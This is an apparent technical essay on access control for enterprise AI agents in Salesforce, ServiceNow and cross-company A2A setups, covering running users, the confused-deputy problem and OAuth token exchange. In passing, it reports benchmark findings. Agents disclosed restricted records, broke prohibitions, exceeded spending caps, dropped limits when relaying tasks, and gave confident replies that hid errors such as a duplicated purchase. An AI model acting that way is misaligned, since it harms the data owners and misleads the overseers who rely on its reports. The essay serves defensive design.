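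| Inbound A2A | Depends on how the gateway maps the caller | Depends on how the gateway maps the caller |

#### Actions and agents that go beyond the running user

Even with Dana as the running user, the agent can return records that she isn't allowed to see. The agent reads records through its actions, and an action can run a flow that a builder has set to system context, which ignores the running user's limits. The reply to Liza recommends system context only for narrow cases that someone has reviewed. Suppose the developer of the 90-day query put it in such a flow and left out the region filter. Dana's agent would get back about 10,000 accounts, a quarter of the org, although she manages only about 300 of them. For that action, the effective permissions are U plus whatever the flow can read.

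An Agentforce agent can also hand work to another agent in the same org. Salesforce lets an employee agent delegate to a service agent but not the other way round, probably because a service agent talking to a member of the public has no logged-in employee for the second agent to run as. The guide doesn't specify whose permissions apply after an employee agent hands Dana's question to a service agent. If the service agent uses its own login, a request that started within U ends up with A. A broker can cause the same problem when it replaces a failed agent, because the replacement may have the same skills but a different running user.

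The timing of the permission check also matters. Agentforce Coworker, a Salesforce assistant that can create and update records, works with the current user's permissions but doesn't check them until the user confirms the change, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. If Dana lacks the permission, the update fails. Checking this late is harmless for an update because nothing changes before the check, but in a read the language model would already have the data and could use it in the reply.

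### ServiceNow and Business Central

ServiceNow, whose platform companies use mainly for IT support and other internal services, offers all three models as settings. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that by default an agent runs as a "dynamic user", meaning the logged-in person who invoked it. Administrators can instead choose an "AI user", a separate login with fixed roles that may have more access than the person asking. For the overlap model, they add role masking, which limits a dynamic-user agent to the person's roles that are also on the agent's list. If Dana has the roles of sales manager, report viewer and contract editor, and the list contains sales manager and case reader, the agent gets only the sales manager role.

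A separate control determines who may invoke the agent. ServiceNow calls it an access control list (ACL) and warns that people often mistake it for a limit on what the agent does. One of its options lets anyone, including guests, invoke the agent. If the agent runs as an AI user, that option would open all of A to the public through the agent's tools.

Masks can build up along a chain. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) sets out the order for a workflow that calls an agent, which in turn calls a tool:

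1. ServiceNow checks Dana's roles against the workflow's ACL.
2. It removes any of her roles that the workflow's mask doesn't list.
3. It checks the remaining roles against the agent's ACL.
4. It applies the agent's mask to the remaining roles.
5. It checks what is left against the tool's ACL.
6. If the tool is a skill with its own mask, it applies that one as well.

Each successive mask can only remove roles from the overlap. However, if an administrator has given the agent an AI user, in step 4 ServiceNow replaces the remaining roles with all the AI user's roles and applies no mask. This can widen a request's permissions at the next agent in the chain, even after two administrators have carefully narrowed them. The ACL check in step 3 still determines whether the workflow may call that agent, but not what the agent may read once it runs.

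Microsoft uses the overlap model for agents in Business Central, its accounting and operations software. An agent there has its own permissions, like any other user, and a task can do only what both the agent and the person who scheduled it are permitted to do. In Microsoft's example, both may read and modify customer records, so the task can too. The person may also delete customer records and post sales orders, but the agent may not, so the task can't. The agent may read the list of items for sale, but the person may not, so the task can't do that either.

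The overlap between the user's permissions and the agent's can change while the task runs. If the agent asks for human help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever responds, who may not be the person who started it. Suppose Dana starts a task and the finance director, who can open all 40,000 accounts, answers the agent's question. If the agent's own login also covers all of them, the overlap grows from 1,200 accounts to 40,000. Microsoft still labels these agent features a preview, although it supports them in production.

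Neither vendor's overlap accounts for Dana's own permissions if her assistant sends the request under a shared login. Both calculations start from whoever the system identifies as the requester, so U would be the shared login's permissions.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

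The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it to open the file. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority in this way to serve a requester who lacks that authority.

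An agent with a fixed account has the same problem as the compiler. Dana's request corresponds to the file name, and the agent's login corresponds to the compiler's permission to write to its directory. When the agent opens another manager's account to answer her, Salesforce checks the agent's login, which can open all 40,000 accounts, and allows the access. The permission system has worked correctly and the log shows no refused access, so an administrator who looks only for errors won't find the leak.

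Dana can receive other accounts without knowing they exist, because the agent picks the records, whereas Tymshare's customer had to know the name of the billing file. HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem* defines the confused deputy problem as someone tricking a more privileged system into exposing data or doing damage. That definition is too narrow for agents, because Dana tricks no one when she asks about northern accounts, and the agent still returns 450 of her colleagues' customers.

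HashiCorp, which sells software for managing credentials, considers the risk especially high when one agent calls another and each uses its own permissions. It would like the user's permissions to pass down the whole chain, so that data the user may not see never reaches the models. Hardy proposed a similar solution, in which the customer would give the compiler a capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. The compiler would then have opened the output file with the customer's authority, and the customer could not have supplied a capability for the billing file. A token issued for Dana, with `bypassUser` set to false, has much the same effect on the Agent API, as long as the agent's actions respect it.

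Builders who want to keep a fixed user account can try to restore Dana's limits inside the agent. The easiest way is to instruct the agent to discuss only accounts that the requester manages. But this leaves the decision to a language model that has already read the other accounts, and it may get it wrong. A filter in the action is much stronger because the query never returns those accounts. The filter still needs reliable information about who is asking. If the assistant supplies Dana's territory as a session variable, the action returns accounts for whatever territory it receives, so a faulty assistant could retrieve accounts from another one. Salesforce warns that session variables from outside systems are an "attack surface".

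When the called agent acts as Dana, she can't use it to exceed her own permissions, which removes the confused deputy problem between them. Her assistant still acts on her behalf, though, and hostile text could lead it to misuse everything in U.

### The case for a fixed account

Some work has no requesting user. Salesforce's integration guide describes an agent that starts when a shopper abandons an expensive cart, chooses a discount, sends the offer and creates a follow-up task, all before any employee knows about it. U is then empty, and so is U ∩ A, so an agent that followed either of those models could do nothing. For such agents, Salesforce recommends a dedicated integration user with only the permissions their actions need.

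Website visitors and people who email customer support have no Salesforce login either. According to the reply to VETHAPRASATH M, the agent user's permissions apply in these channels regardless of what the anonymous customer could see. If the agent answers questions about orders, its login has to cover every customer's orders, and keeping one customer from seeing another's depends on the action that verifies who is asking. The company can't avoid this confused deputy problem, so that check has to be in code rather than in the agent's instructions.

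Companies also have reasons to give an agent its own login even when the requester has one. Glean's *Agent identity* describes a triage agent that reads support tickets and suggests fixes. It borrowed the identity of whoever ran it, so it worked only for colleagues who already had access to every system it used. When a senior person ran it, it had far more access than triage required. Long tasks had problems when the borrowed tokens expired. Glean sells agents with their own identities, so it has an interest in this argument, but a company that has tried to share one agent across several teams will probably recognise the problems.

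Glean and Salesforce disagree about the audit trail. Salesforce prefers per-user logins because every action then has a person's name on it. Glean objects that the log credited the agent's fixes to a person who had never read them. Recording the person and the software separately in the log resolves both concerns. Salesforce says that its Event Monitoring logs record both the authenticated user and the name of the connected app, and it recommends a separate connection for each assistant so that each one's traffic is easy to identify. A company can then tell whether Dana or her assistant opened a record.

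How much harm a fixed account can do depends on how much access administrators give it. The login that Salesforce's command creates starts with three permission sets, and it can reach all 40,000 customer accounts only if someone grants it that access. But for Dana's question in her own company's org, no fixed set of permissions gives every manager complete answers without also exposing their colleagues' customers. The company should have the agent run as Dana or, where the product allows it, with only the permissions that Dana and the agent share.

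At the distributor, a fixed account is hard to avoid. Dana has no login there, so the distributor will probably create one for her whole company and limit it to what the two firms have agreed to share. That protects the distributor's other customers. But the agent will give the same answer to Dana, a trainee and the managing director, because all three use the same login. Dana's company would have to enforce any differences in access itself, by filtering the reply or deciding who may send the question.

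### What the caller can find out

The assistant receives little information about these settings. In the Agent API examples, the login response includes an identifier for the token's user, but the response that opens a session doesn't identify the running user. None of the 14 fields on an Agent Card identifies the running user either. An assistant that sets `bypassUser` to true therefore uses the agent's login without information about what that login can reach.

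Dana's company can find out much more about its own org than about the distributor's. Its administrators, unlike ordinary users, can open the agent user in Setup, and its event logs for the hosted MCP servers record who made each call and which objects, such as accounts or cases, the call affected. The distributor has the same screens and logs, but only its own administrators can open them.

| What the caller may want to know | Own-org case | Partner-org case |
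|---|---|---|
| Whose token the assistant is using (Agent API) | The login response identifies the user | The login response identifies the user, but not what that user may reach |
| Whether `bypassUser` is true or false | The assistant sets it | The assistant sets it, if the partner offers the Agent API |
| Whether a service agent or an employee agent answers | Administrators can look it up in the agent's configuration | The partner would have to disclose it |
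| What the running user may reach | Administrators can check the profile, permission sets and sharing rules | The partner would have to disclose it, and the caller can't verify it |
| Whether any action ignores the running user's limits | Developers can inspect the flows and Apex code | The partner would have to disclose it, and the caller can't verify it |
| Which agent answered, if a broker chose it | The company can log this at its own gateway and broker | The broker hides its choice |
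| Which user and objects a hosted MCP call involved | Event logs show both | Only the partner has the logs |
| Whether any of these settings has changed | The company controls changes and can keep a record | The partner can change them without notice |

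## What is lost when a sentence replaces a defined call

Even when the called agent runs with exactly Dana's permissions, it can return the wrong list to her assistant, because it still has to choose among the records it is allowed to open.

### The parts of a defined call

The developer's 90-day query might look like this in SOQL, the Salesforce Object Query Language, which programs use to read Salesforce records:

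```sql
SELECT Id, Name
FROM Account
WHERE Region__c = 'North'
AND Id IN (
  SELECT AccountId FROM Contract
  WHERE EndDate = NEXT_N_DAYS:90
  AND Renewal_Signed__c = false
)
```

Names ending in `__c` mark fields the company added to its own org. A program that sends this query specifies the operation, object, fields, filter and result format, but Dana's sentence specifies very little of this.

| Part of the call | In the query | In "Which northern accounts may not renew?" |
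|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read records | Reading is implied, but the agent could also take another action it has, such as creating a follow-up task |
| Object | Accounts and their contracts | Accounts, plus whatever else the agent decides to consult |
| Fields | ID and name | Up to the agent |
| Filter | Region is North, the contract ends within 90 days, and no one has signed a renewal | "Northern" and "may not renew" |
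| Result format | Rows with two columns | The assistant can ask for text or JSON, but the agent decides what goes in it |

Mistakes in a defined call are also easier to notice, because they tend to produce errors. Salesforce returns one if the developer misspells `Region__c`, for example. But if the assistant uses "northern" in a sense that the agent's builders never considered, it gets a plausible list and no error to signal that the request may have been misread.

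A defined call can still send data to a system that shouldn't have it. Suppose a tool for finding expiring accounts takes a region, a number of days and a free-text note, and the assistant's model puts a customer's profit margin in the note. The call is valid, but it has leaked the margin. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of such leaks, uses allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*) for a policy's decision on whether a piece of data *d* from source *s* may go to recipient *r*, for purpose *p*, in field *f*. A model violates the policy when it has *d* in its context and puts it in *f* without permission, even if *f* fits the tool's input format. The definition also covers a field that depends on the protected value without repeating it, such as a list sorted by margin.

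### Two queries for one question

Call the developer's version the contract query. An agent that can search accounts, contracts and cases could just as sensibly look for customers who have cut back their use of the software and are waiting for help with a serious problem. That would be the usage query:

```sql
SELECT Id, Name
FROM Account
WHERE Region__c = 'North'
AND Usage_Change__c <= -20
AND Id IN (
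  SELECT AccountId FROM Case
  WHERE IsClosed = false
  AND Priority = 'High'
)
```

Here are six invented accounts, all in the North region, with the result of each query.

| Account | Contract ends in | Renewal signed | Change in use | Open urgent cases | Contract query | Usage query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Freight | 25 days | No | +5% | 0 | Returned | |
| Birch Dental | 40 days | Yes | −35% | 2 | | Returned |
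| Cedar Labs | 50 days | No | −40% | 1 | Returned | Returned |
| Dunmore Foods | 80 days | No | −2% | 0 | Returned | |
| Elm Insurance | 150 days | No | −50% | 3 | | Returned |
| Fern Hotels | 300 days | No | +10% | 0 | | |

Each query returns three accounts, and only Cedar Labs appears in both lists. Neither list is obviously right. The contract query leaves out Elm Insurance because its contract has 150 days left, even though its use of the software has halved and it has three urgent complaints open. The usage query includes Birch Dental, which has already signed its renewal.

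Dana's assistant gets something like "Three northern accounts may not renew: Alder Freight, Cedar Labs and Dunmore Foods." If the agent had run the usage query instead, the sentence would have had the same form and still listed three accounts, but two of them would have been different. The agent may add a reason, such as "their contracts end soon", which helps, but the model writes both the reason and the list, and the assistant has no query to check either against.

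Each ambiguous term multiplies the number of defensible queries. "Northern" has at least three meanings here (sales territory, billing address and place of use). "May not renew" could have four, since it could mean the usage condition or the contract condition with a window of 30, 60 or 90 days. Together they give at least 12 defensible queries for one six-word question.

A more capable model doesn't solve this by itself, because some of the information it needs is in neither the sentence nor the database. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, includes a task where the model must build an agent that answers managers' questions about a Salesforce-style database. The model gets a description of the tables but not the working conventions, such as how the company defines a date window or breaks a tie between categories. It can learn those only by asking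 a simulated customer.

The same task scores the evidence that an agent cites with an F1-style measure, which combines precision (P, the share of cited records that belong in the answer) and recall (R, the share of correct records that the agent cited) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). An agent that ran the usage query for a manager who meant the contract query would have P = R = 1/3 and score 1/3. Dana's company can calculate this in a test because it knows which query it meant, but in daily use the assistant has no correct list to compare with.

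Two companies may define the same term differently, and both definitions may be legitimate. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Salesforce's AI researchers describe a negotiation in which one company's agent says "firm price" to mean a final offer, and the other's takes it for an opening bid. They want industry experts to write standard message formats that define such terms, somewhere between free language and a rigid API. They acknowledge that A2A doesn't provide these formats yet.

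Eon's case for delegation is strongest here, because the distributor's agent would at least apply the distributor's own definition, but Dana's company still needs to find out what that definition is.

### No operation name for a policy to check

A sentence also causes trouble for security staff, who need to decide in advance what each agent may do. They usually enforce these decisions with a policy engine, a program that checks each request against a set of rules and allows or denies it. The engine may run on the gateway that agent traffic passes through.

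With MCP, access rules are easy to write because each request contains the name of a tool. A company can allow `find_expiring_accounts` and deny `update_account`. In A2A, no data field identifies the skill or operation the caller wants. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and discovery software for agents, goes through the fields one by one. A message has identifiers, a role, its content, metadata and a list of extensions, and a task adds a status, artifacts and a history.

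Google Cloud's *Message*, a reference page for the message format, lists no field for a skill either. According to Workato's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for a connector that sends A2A messages from automated workflows, the protocol can't route a message to a specific skill. Workato displays the called agent's skills as a hint beside the box where the user types the message, and the called agent chooses one based on the text.

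The Agent Card doesn't fill the gap because, although it can list the scopes, or kinds of access, that each skill requires, the caller never has to state which skill it is using. Suppose the distributor's agent has one skill for reporting on renewals and another for changing discounts, and Dana's company wants its own assistant to use only the renewals skill. The company's gateway can allow or block the distributor's agent as a whole. It could also have a language model classify each outgoing sentence, but the model may interpret a sentence differently from the called agent. For example, "Which northern accounts may not renew, and what would keep them?" could reasonably go to either skill.

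The operation becomes definite later, when the distributor's agent chooses an action and calls it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that this is the moment to decide whether the action is allowed. Its reasoning comes from classical access control, which authorizes specific operations rather than whole programs. A2A permits this because it leaves the authorization logic to whoever builds the agent. But the check then runs in the distributor's system under the distributor's rules, and Dana's company can't add a rule of its own.

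### The proposal to declare the operation

AGNTCY proposes that the caller state the operation alongside the sentence. A2A lets developers add their own structured data to a message as an extension, so the change needs no new version of the protocol. Adapted to Dana's question, a message with such a declaration could look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-002",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
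    "parts": [{"text": "Which northern accounts may not renew?"}],
    "metadata": {
      "(URI of the extension)": {
        "skillId": "renewals",
        "actions": ["read"],
        "resources": ["object:Account", "object:Contract"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The called agent would state on its card that it supports the extension, and the caller would activate it with a request header. A policy engine could then check a skill, an action and a list of resources before the agent does any work. No one had registered such an extension when AGNTCY published the proposal, and the example in the proposal is only an illustration.

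The proposal depends on the rule that a declaration may narrow the caller's rights but never widen them, because the caller writes the declaration and the called agent has no grounds to believe it. If P is what the caller may already do and D is what it declares, the caller's rights for this message are P ∩ D. Suppose Dana's company may read accounts, contracts and cases at the distributor. If its assistant declares only accounts and contracts, the called agent shouldn't read any cases. If the assistant also declares that it wants to delete accounts, it gains no right to do so, because deletion isn't in P.

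An agent that treated the declaration as a grant would give the caller P ∪ D. Any caller could then gain the right to delete accounts by writing the word "delete", and the agent would carry out the deletion with its own authority, just as Tymshare's compiler used its own authority to overwrite the billing file. The A2A project's guidance on extensions rules this out because an extension must not bypass an agent's main security controls.

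The called agent also has to compare the declaration with the work it infers from the sentence. It should continue only when that work lies inside P ∩ D. Otherwise, it should reject the message, or pause the task and ask for authorization.

This check could rule out some misreadings. The usage query reads cases, which the example doesn't declare, so an agent that chose it would have to stop. But the contract query passes whether its window is 30, 60 or 90 days, because all three versions read the same objects. Under the proposal, a policy engine receives a rough description of the work, and the called agent chooses the filter. A declaration that also fixed the filter would be close to an ordinary tool call with typed inputs.

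An agent that doesn't support the extension ignores the declaration and works as before. Dana's company would therefore have to confirm with the distributor that the extension is supported before relying on it.

### How often CRM agents get the answer wrong

Researchers have measured how well agents work with customer records. An agent can give a correct answer to someone who shouldn't have it, so the figures for wrong answers and improper disclosure should be considered separately.

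*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce AI Research, is the best-known early test. It uses two Salesforce orgs filled with synthetic records, 29,101 for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The test has 4,280 questions and requests in all: 100 questions for each of 19 tasks in each org, plus 480 requests for confidential information. The tasks cover database questions, text searches, company policy and fixed workflows. Agents can run SOQL queries and keyword searches.

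Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the nine models, with 54.1% correct in the business org and 58.3% in the consumer org. On database questions, which are the closest to Dana's, it got 57.6% and 64.9%. When a simulated user gave out the necessary details bit by bit, so that the agent had to ask for them, Gemini's overall scores fell to 35.1% and 30.0%. The researchers read 20 of its failures, and in nine the agent had never collected all the information it needed. Models that asked more questions generally did better. These models are now well out of date, but their tendency not to ask for missing details still matters for an ambiguous question.

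In October 2026, a Salesforce team published a harder kind of test. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gave 16 systems 555 tasks across nine business areas, including customer support, payments and sales. Each task has its own checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, changed the right records and left the others alone. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check. Success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56.35%.

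The new scores are higher, but they don't show how much agents have improved since 2025, because the tasks differ. CRMArena-Pro mostly tests whether the agent finds the right answer, while many of the newer tasks require it to carry out a transaction. Neither benchmark tested the Agentforce product itself.

The most useful result for a calling company is that an agent can look more successful from its replies than it is. The language model that graded the replies saw only the user's instructions and the agent's visible messages, which is about what a calling agent sees. For the four systems the team examined this way, a score based on the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and the error showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which had 310 points instead of 155. A question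 like Dana's changes no records, so the same gap may not apply to it, but her assistant would be just as unable to spot a wrong query from the reply.

Results also vary between repeated runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.20% of tasks. Dana could ask the same question on Monday and Tuesday and get a right answer, then a wrong one, with no change to the agent.

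### How often agents disclose what they shouldn't

Huang and colleagues also asked their agents for other customers' personal details, internal company figures and confidential business rules, all of which the agents should have refused to provide. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the time. When the team added an instruction to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24.2% of them in single exchanges, and its success on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

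They conclude that confidentiality often reduces performance, but the pattern looks less regular in their table. In single exchanges, seven of the nine models either lost less than one percentage point or improved. In longer conversations, the losses were larger, up to 11 points, and the instruction was less effective.

These agents could read the confidential records, so only the model's judgement could prevent their disclosure. If a company sets up the running user's permissions properly, the platform blocks many requests for such records before the model receives any data. The near-zero refusal rate is therefore mainly evidence against relying on a model's judgement for access control.

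The newer Salesforce benchmark includes 165 tasks that explicitly prohibit certain actions, such as calling particular tools or using other people's identifiers. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 2,408 of 2,640 attempts (91.2%) and broke at least one in the other 232, though some of those violations were forbidden changes rather than disclosures. They completed the whole task in only 66.8% of attempts. The 91.2% figure somewhat overstates how well agents follow rules, because an agent that does nothing breaks none.

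Neither benchmark has one agent pass a request to another. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), from LMU Munich, Microsoft and Notre Dame, simulates a workplace in which an agent relays a person's question to a specialist agent with wider access. An inventory lists the fields that person may receive. Restricted information reached the person in 70 of 90 runs across ten models. The specialist could check what the person was allowed to see but never did. The relaying agent rarely stopped a disclosure, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73.

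In the personnel cases, salaries never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs. The models presumably treat salaries as sensitive and protect other restricted fields less reliably.

When Ma and colleagues changed the workflow to pass the requester's permissions along with the request, there were no unauthorized disclosures in 20 new runs, and the agent still answered every time. They designed the workplace to expose this failure and retested it with only one setup, so the failure rate of 70 in 90 is weak evidence of how often it happens in real companies. The comparison is still informative because they changed the workflow but not the models.

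Agents are also more likely to take a restricted action when they can't see whether it is allowed. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, compared cases in which the company's records clearly denied permission with cases in which the evidence was missing. Models carried out the restricted action in 3.5% of the clear cases and 10.3% of the cases with missing evidence, a difference of 6.8 points (95% interval 1.9 to 13.0). Of the 100 wrongful actions taken without the evidence, 61 came from four privacy tasks, which required a complete running count or a particular person's consent. Outside those tasks the difference was much smaller. An agent that receives only Dana's sentence is in a position similar to the cases with missing evidence if nothing tells it what she may see.

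A caller can write limits into the sentence, such as "use contract dates only and don't contact any customers", but they can disappear when one agent rewords the task for another. A defined call would carry them as fixed values. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for an audit of support tickets containing sensitive data, and for a draft to be reviewed before any outside notice. A lead agent passed this limit to two supervisors. One left it out of the instructions to its two workers, and both sent the record out. The other branch, which still had the limit, stopped at the draft.

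### Salesforce's argument about the missing contract

When an outside agent replaces a traditional integration and connects through the Headless 360 record tools, there is, in Salesforce's words, "no traditional API contract" to limit what it can do. The customer may not know which model the agent runs on or what its builders have forbidden it to do, so Salesforce advises customers not to rely on those safeguards. Salesforce concludes that object permissions, field-level security and sharing rules must now set the limits that the contract used to set.

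The record tools are defined calls with names and inputs, but an input that accepts any query defines very little. A rule that allows `run_query` allows the contract query, the usage query and a query for every account in the org. The record tools still give Dana's company one advantage, because it can log the exact query and read it later. When the assistant delegates the sentence to an Agentforce agent, the assistant never receives the query.

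Salesforce wrote its argument for companies that own data and have to protect it from outside agents. A company that sends requests has a similar problem, because the skills listed on an Agent Card don't define what an answer means.

### When user permissions bound the damage

One could argue that a loose request does little harm as long as the user's permissions still apply. If the agent runs as Dana, even a bizarre interpretation of "northern" can show her only accounts she could have opened herself.

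This reply is right about disclosure to Dana if the agent runs with her permissions, its actions don't run in system context, and only she gets the answer. The workplace experiment supports it, since disclosures stopped once the requester's permissions were sent with the request. A company that meets these conditions in its own org has removed the worst risk of sending a sentence.

But permissions don't prevent wrong answers. Dana may open all six accounts in the table, so the permission system accepts both the contract query and the usage query. Permissions can even make an answer misleading. In the earlier arithmetic, about 750 accounts with a northern billing address had contracts ending within 90 days, and Dana could open about 300 of them. An agent that runs as her will find only those 300. If it then writes "300 northern accounts may not renew", it has stayed within her permissions,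 but a director who reads the sentence in Dana's report will think it covers the whole north. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests for this problem, in which a system stays within its access but words its answer so that readers overlook the limit.

User permissions also apply to one record or action at a time, but harm can come from many permitted actions combined. Dana may open any of her 1,200 accounts, but her company might not want all of them exported in one afternoon. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulated workplaces, several service agents could each pay a customer a small amount of compensation. Each agent stayed within its own limit, but their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs.

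The permissions also don't cover where the answer goes next. They let Dana read a margin or a complaint, but whether her assistant may paste it into a message to the distributor depends on the recipient and the purpose, which a Salesforce permission set doesn't record.

The reply is weakest in the partner-org case, where a loose request is limited only by what the distributor's account for Dana's company can open. If the distributor has reused an existing integration account with wide access, Dana's six-word request could return almost anything in the org, and her company couldn't know that in advance.

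## Carrying the user's identity and limits across the company boundary

Before opening more records to Dana's assistant, the distributor needs evidence it can check about who Dana is, which program is acting for her and what she has allowed that program to do. A line in the request such as "I am asking for Dana, a regional manager" is not enough, because any program can write it.

### OAuth tokens and scopes

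Most web services handle such evidence with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves the calendar's request. The airline's authorization server, which issues credentials, then gives the calendar an access token to send with each request.

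When Dana asks about accounts in her own company's org, her assistant corresponds to the calendar and Salesforce to the airline. The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels such as `accounts.read` that name a permitted kind of access. A scope limits what the program may do and gives the user no extra permissions. If Dana's token has only `accounts.read`, the assistant can read her 1,200 accounts but can't edit them, even though Dana can edit them herself. Whoever runs the authorization server chooses the labels and decides what each one covers, and some cover nearly everything the user can access.

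OAuth also lets a program keep its access while the user is away. An authorization server can issue a refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A program that holds both an access token and a refresh token can act for Dana long after she has closed the window, and so can anyone who copies them.

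### Token exchange

The assistant could pass Dana's token to the called agent, but Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that an agent that replays its user's token destroys the accountability that made OAuth useful. Glean had much the same complaint about its triage agent, because the log credited the agent's fixes to a person.

Token exchange, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 8693 in 2020, identifies the person and the program separately. A program sends the authorization server a subject token for the person and, optionally, an actor token for itself, and specifies the service and scopes it is requesting. If the server's policy allows the combination, it issues a new token containing named statements called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the person, and the `act` claim identifies the program acting for them.

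Suppose the called agent runs in the org of Dana's company and has to fetch contract end dates from the company's billing system. It exchanges the token it received from the assistant for one that the billing system will accept. Decoded, an invented token of this kind could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "(address of the company's login server)",
  "aud": "(address of the billing system)",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
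  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "renewals-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sales-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The outer `act` identifies the called agent, which is the current actor, and the inner `act` identifies the assistant that gave it the task. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token is valid from 09:00 to 09:05 UTC on 7 December 2026. The issuer signs the token so the billing system can detect any change. The signature doesn't hide the contents, so anyone who obtains the token can read them.

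RFC 8693 requires the billing system to base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treats earlier actors in the chain as information only. Suppose Dana's company lets the assistant see contract dates but not prices. When the called agent contacts the billing system, the assistant is an earlier actor, so the billing system doesn't consider its restriction. The authorization server therefore has to include the restriction in the new token's scope during the exchange. The standard lets the server's policy determine how broad that scope is, so a carelessly written policy can drop the restriction without violating the standard.

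### Why this is harder between companies

In that example, one login server authenticates everyone, and the billing system trusts it. The distributor has its own login server and users. According to Otsuka and colleagues, when an agent crosses such a boundary, the receiving service usually has no existing basis for trusting the other company's identity provider (the service where staff log in), no shared way to read the scopes in its tokens, and no way to check that the other side built the delegation chain properly. The distributor can verify the signature on Dana's token and still have no reason to act on it.

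The assistant also needs its own identity. An OAuth server gives each registered program a client identifier, but Hardt (2026) notes in *AAuth Protocol* that an identifier from Google means nothing at GitHub. Someone at Dana's company would have to register the assistant with the distributor's authorization server, then receive a secret, store it safely and replace it periodically. AGNTCY points out that this work recurs for every partner and every agent. A company with 12 agents, the average in the survey of 1,050 IT leaders, and 20 partners could have 240 registrations to maintain.

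Dana also isn't in the distributor's user directory. The distributor can give her whole company one account, which loses detail about individual users. It can create guest accounts for Dana and the 32 other regional managers, but then someone has to tell it when one of them changes jobs. Or it can accept her company's word that she is a regional manager for the north and apply its own rules to that role. This last option scales best, but it relies on another firm's personnel records. If Dana moved to marketing in March and nobody updated her role, the distributor would keep showing her contract data.

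Dana's company may not want to send her name, since a partner that receives a name with every question can build up a record of what each employee is working on. South and colleagues raise a similar worry about identity providers, which can follow an agent's activity across many services. One remedy they mention is a pseudonymous identifier that is different for each service. The distributor would see the same code each time Dana asked, but another partner would see a different one.

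Many firms don't give their agents separate identities even internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A partner that receives a shared key can't tell which agent is calling, much less which employee it is acting for.

### Client ID Metadata Documents, cross-app access and Trusted Agent Identity

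Client ID Metadata Documents would remove the registration step. The assistant's developers publish a small file at a web address their company controls, and the assistant uses that address as its client identifier. The distributor's authorization server fetches the file, finds the location of the assistant's public keys and checks that the assistant holds the matching private key. Neither company has to store a shared secret. According to AGNTCY, the proposal was still an Internet-Draft, an IETF working document, in August 2026. The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules already recommends it for clients with no earlier registration, and deprecates the older method of letting programs register themselves.

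The distributor learns from this that whoever controls the web address also runs the assistant. It still has to decide whether to deal with that company, and it learns nothing about Dana.

The Identity Assertion grant, which the login provider Okta promotes as Cross App Access, carries information about the user. When Dana logs in at her company's identity provider, the assistant receives proof of that login. The assistant exchanges the proof at the identity provider for a short-lived signed statement addressed to one other application. That application's authorization server accepts the statement and returns an ordinary access token for Dana. She doesn't have to approve another request, and her company's administrators decide at the identity provider which applications may connect.

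The grant works only if the second application already accepts logins from the same identity provider. That suits the own-org case, where a company's staff can log in to Salesforce through the company's identity provider. The distributor's org accepts the distributor's logins, so it would reject a statement about Dana unless the two firms had connected their identity systems. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the grant as a draft in 2025. Drafts can change, so a company should check that both applications support the same version.

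According to Salesforce's integration guide, a user of older software logs in once, and one application calls other services for her, usually within one company. But an agent's request can spread through several agents and tools, any of which may belong to a different organisation. Salesforce offers a MuleSoft product, Trusted Agent Identity, to handle this. Before Dana's company relies on it for calls to the distributor, it should ask Salesforce about the product's release status, whether its tokens list Dana and the assistant separately, and what the distributor would need to install to read them.

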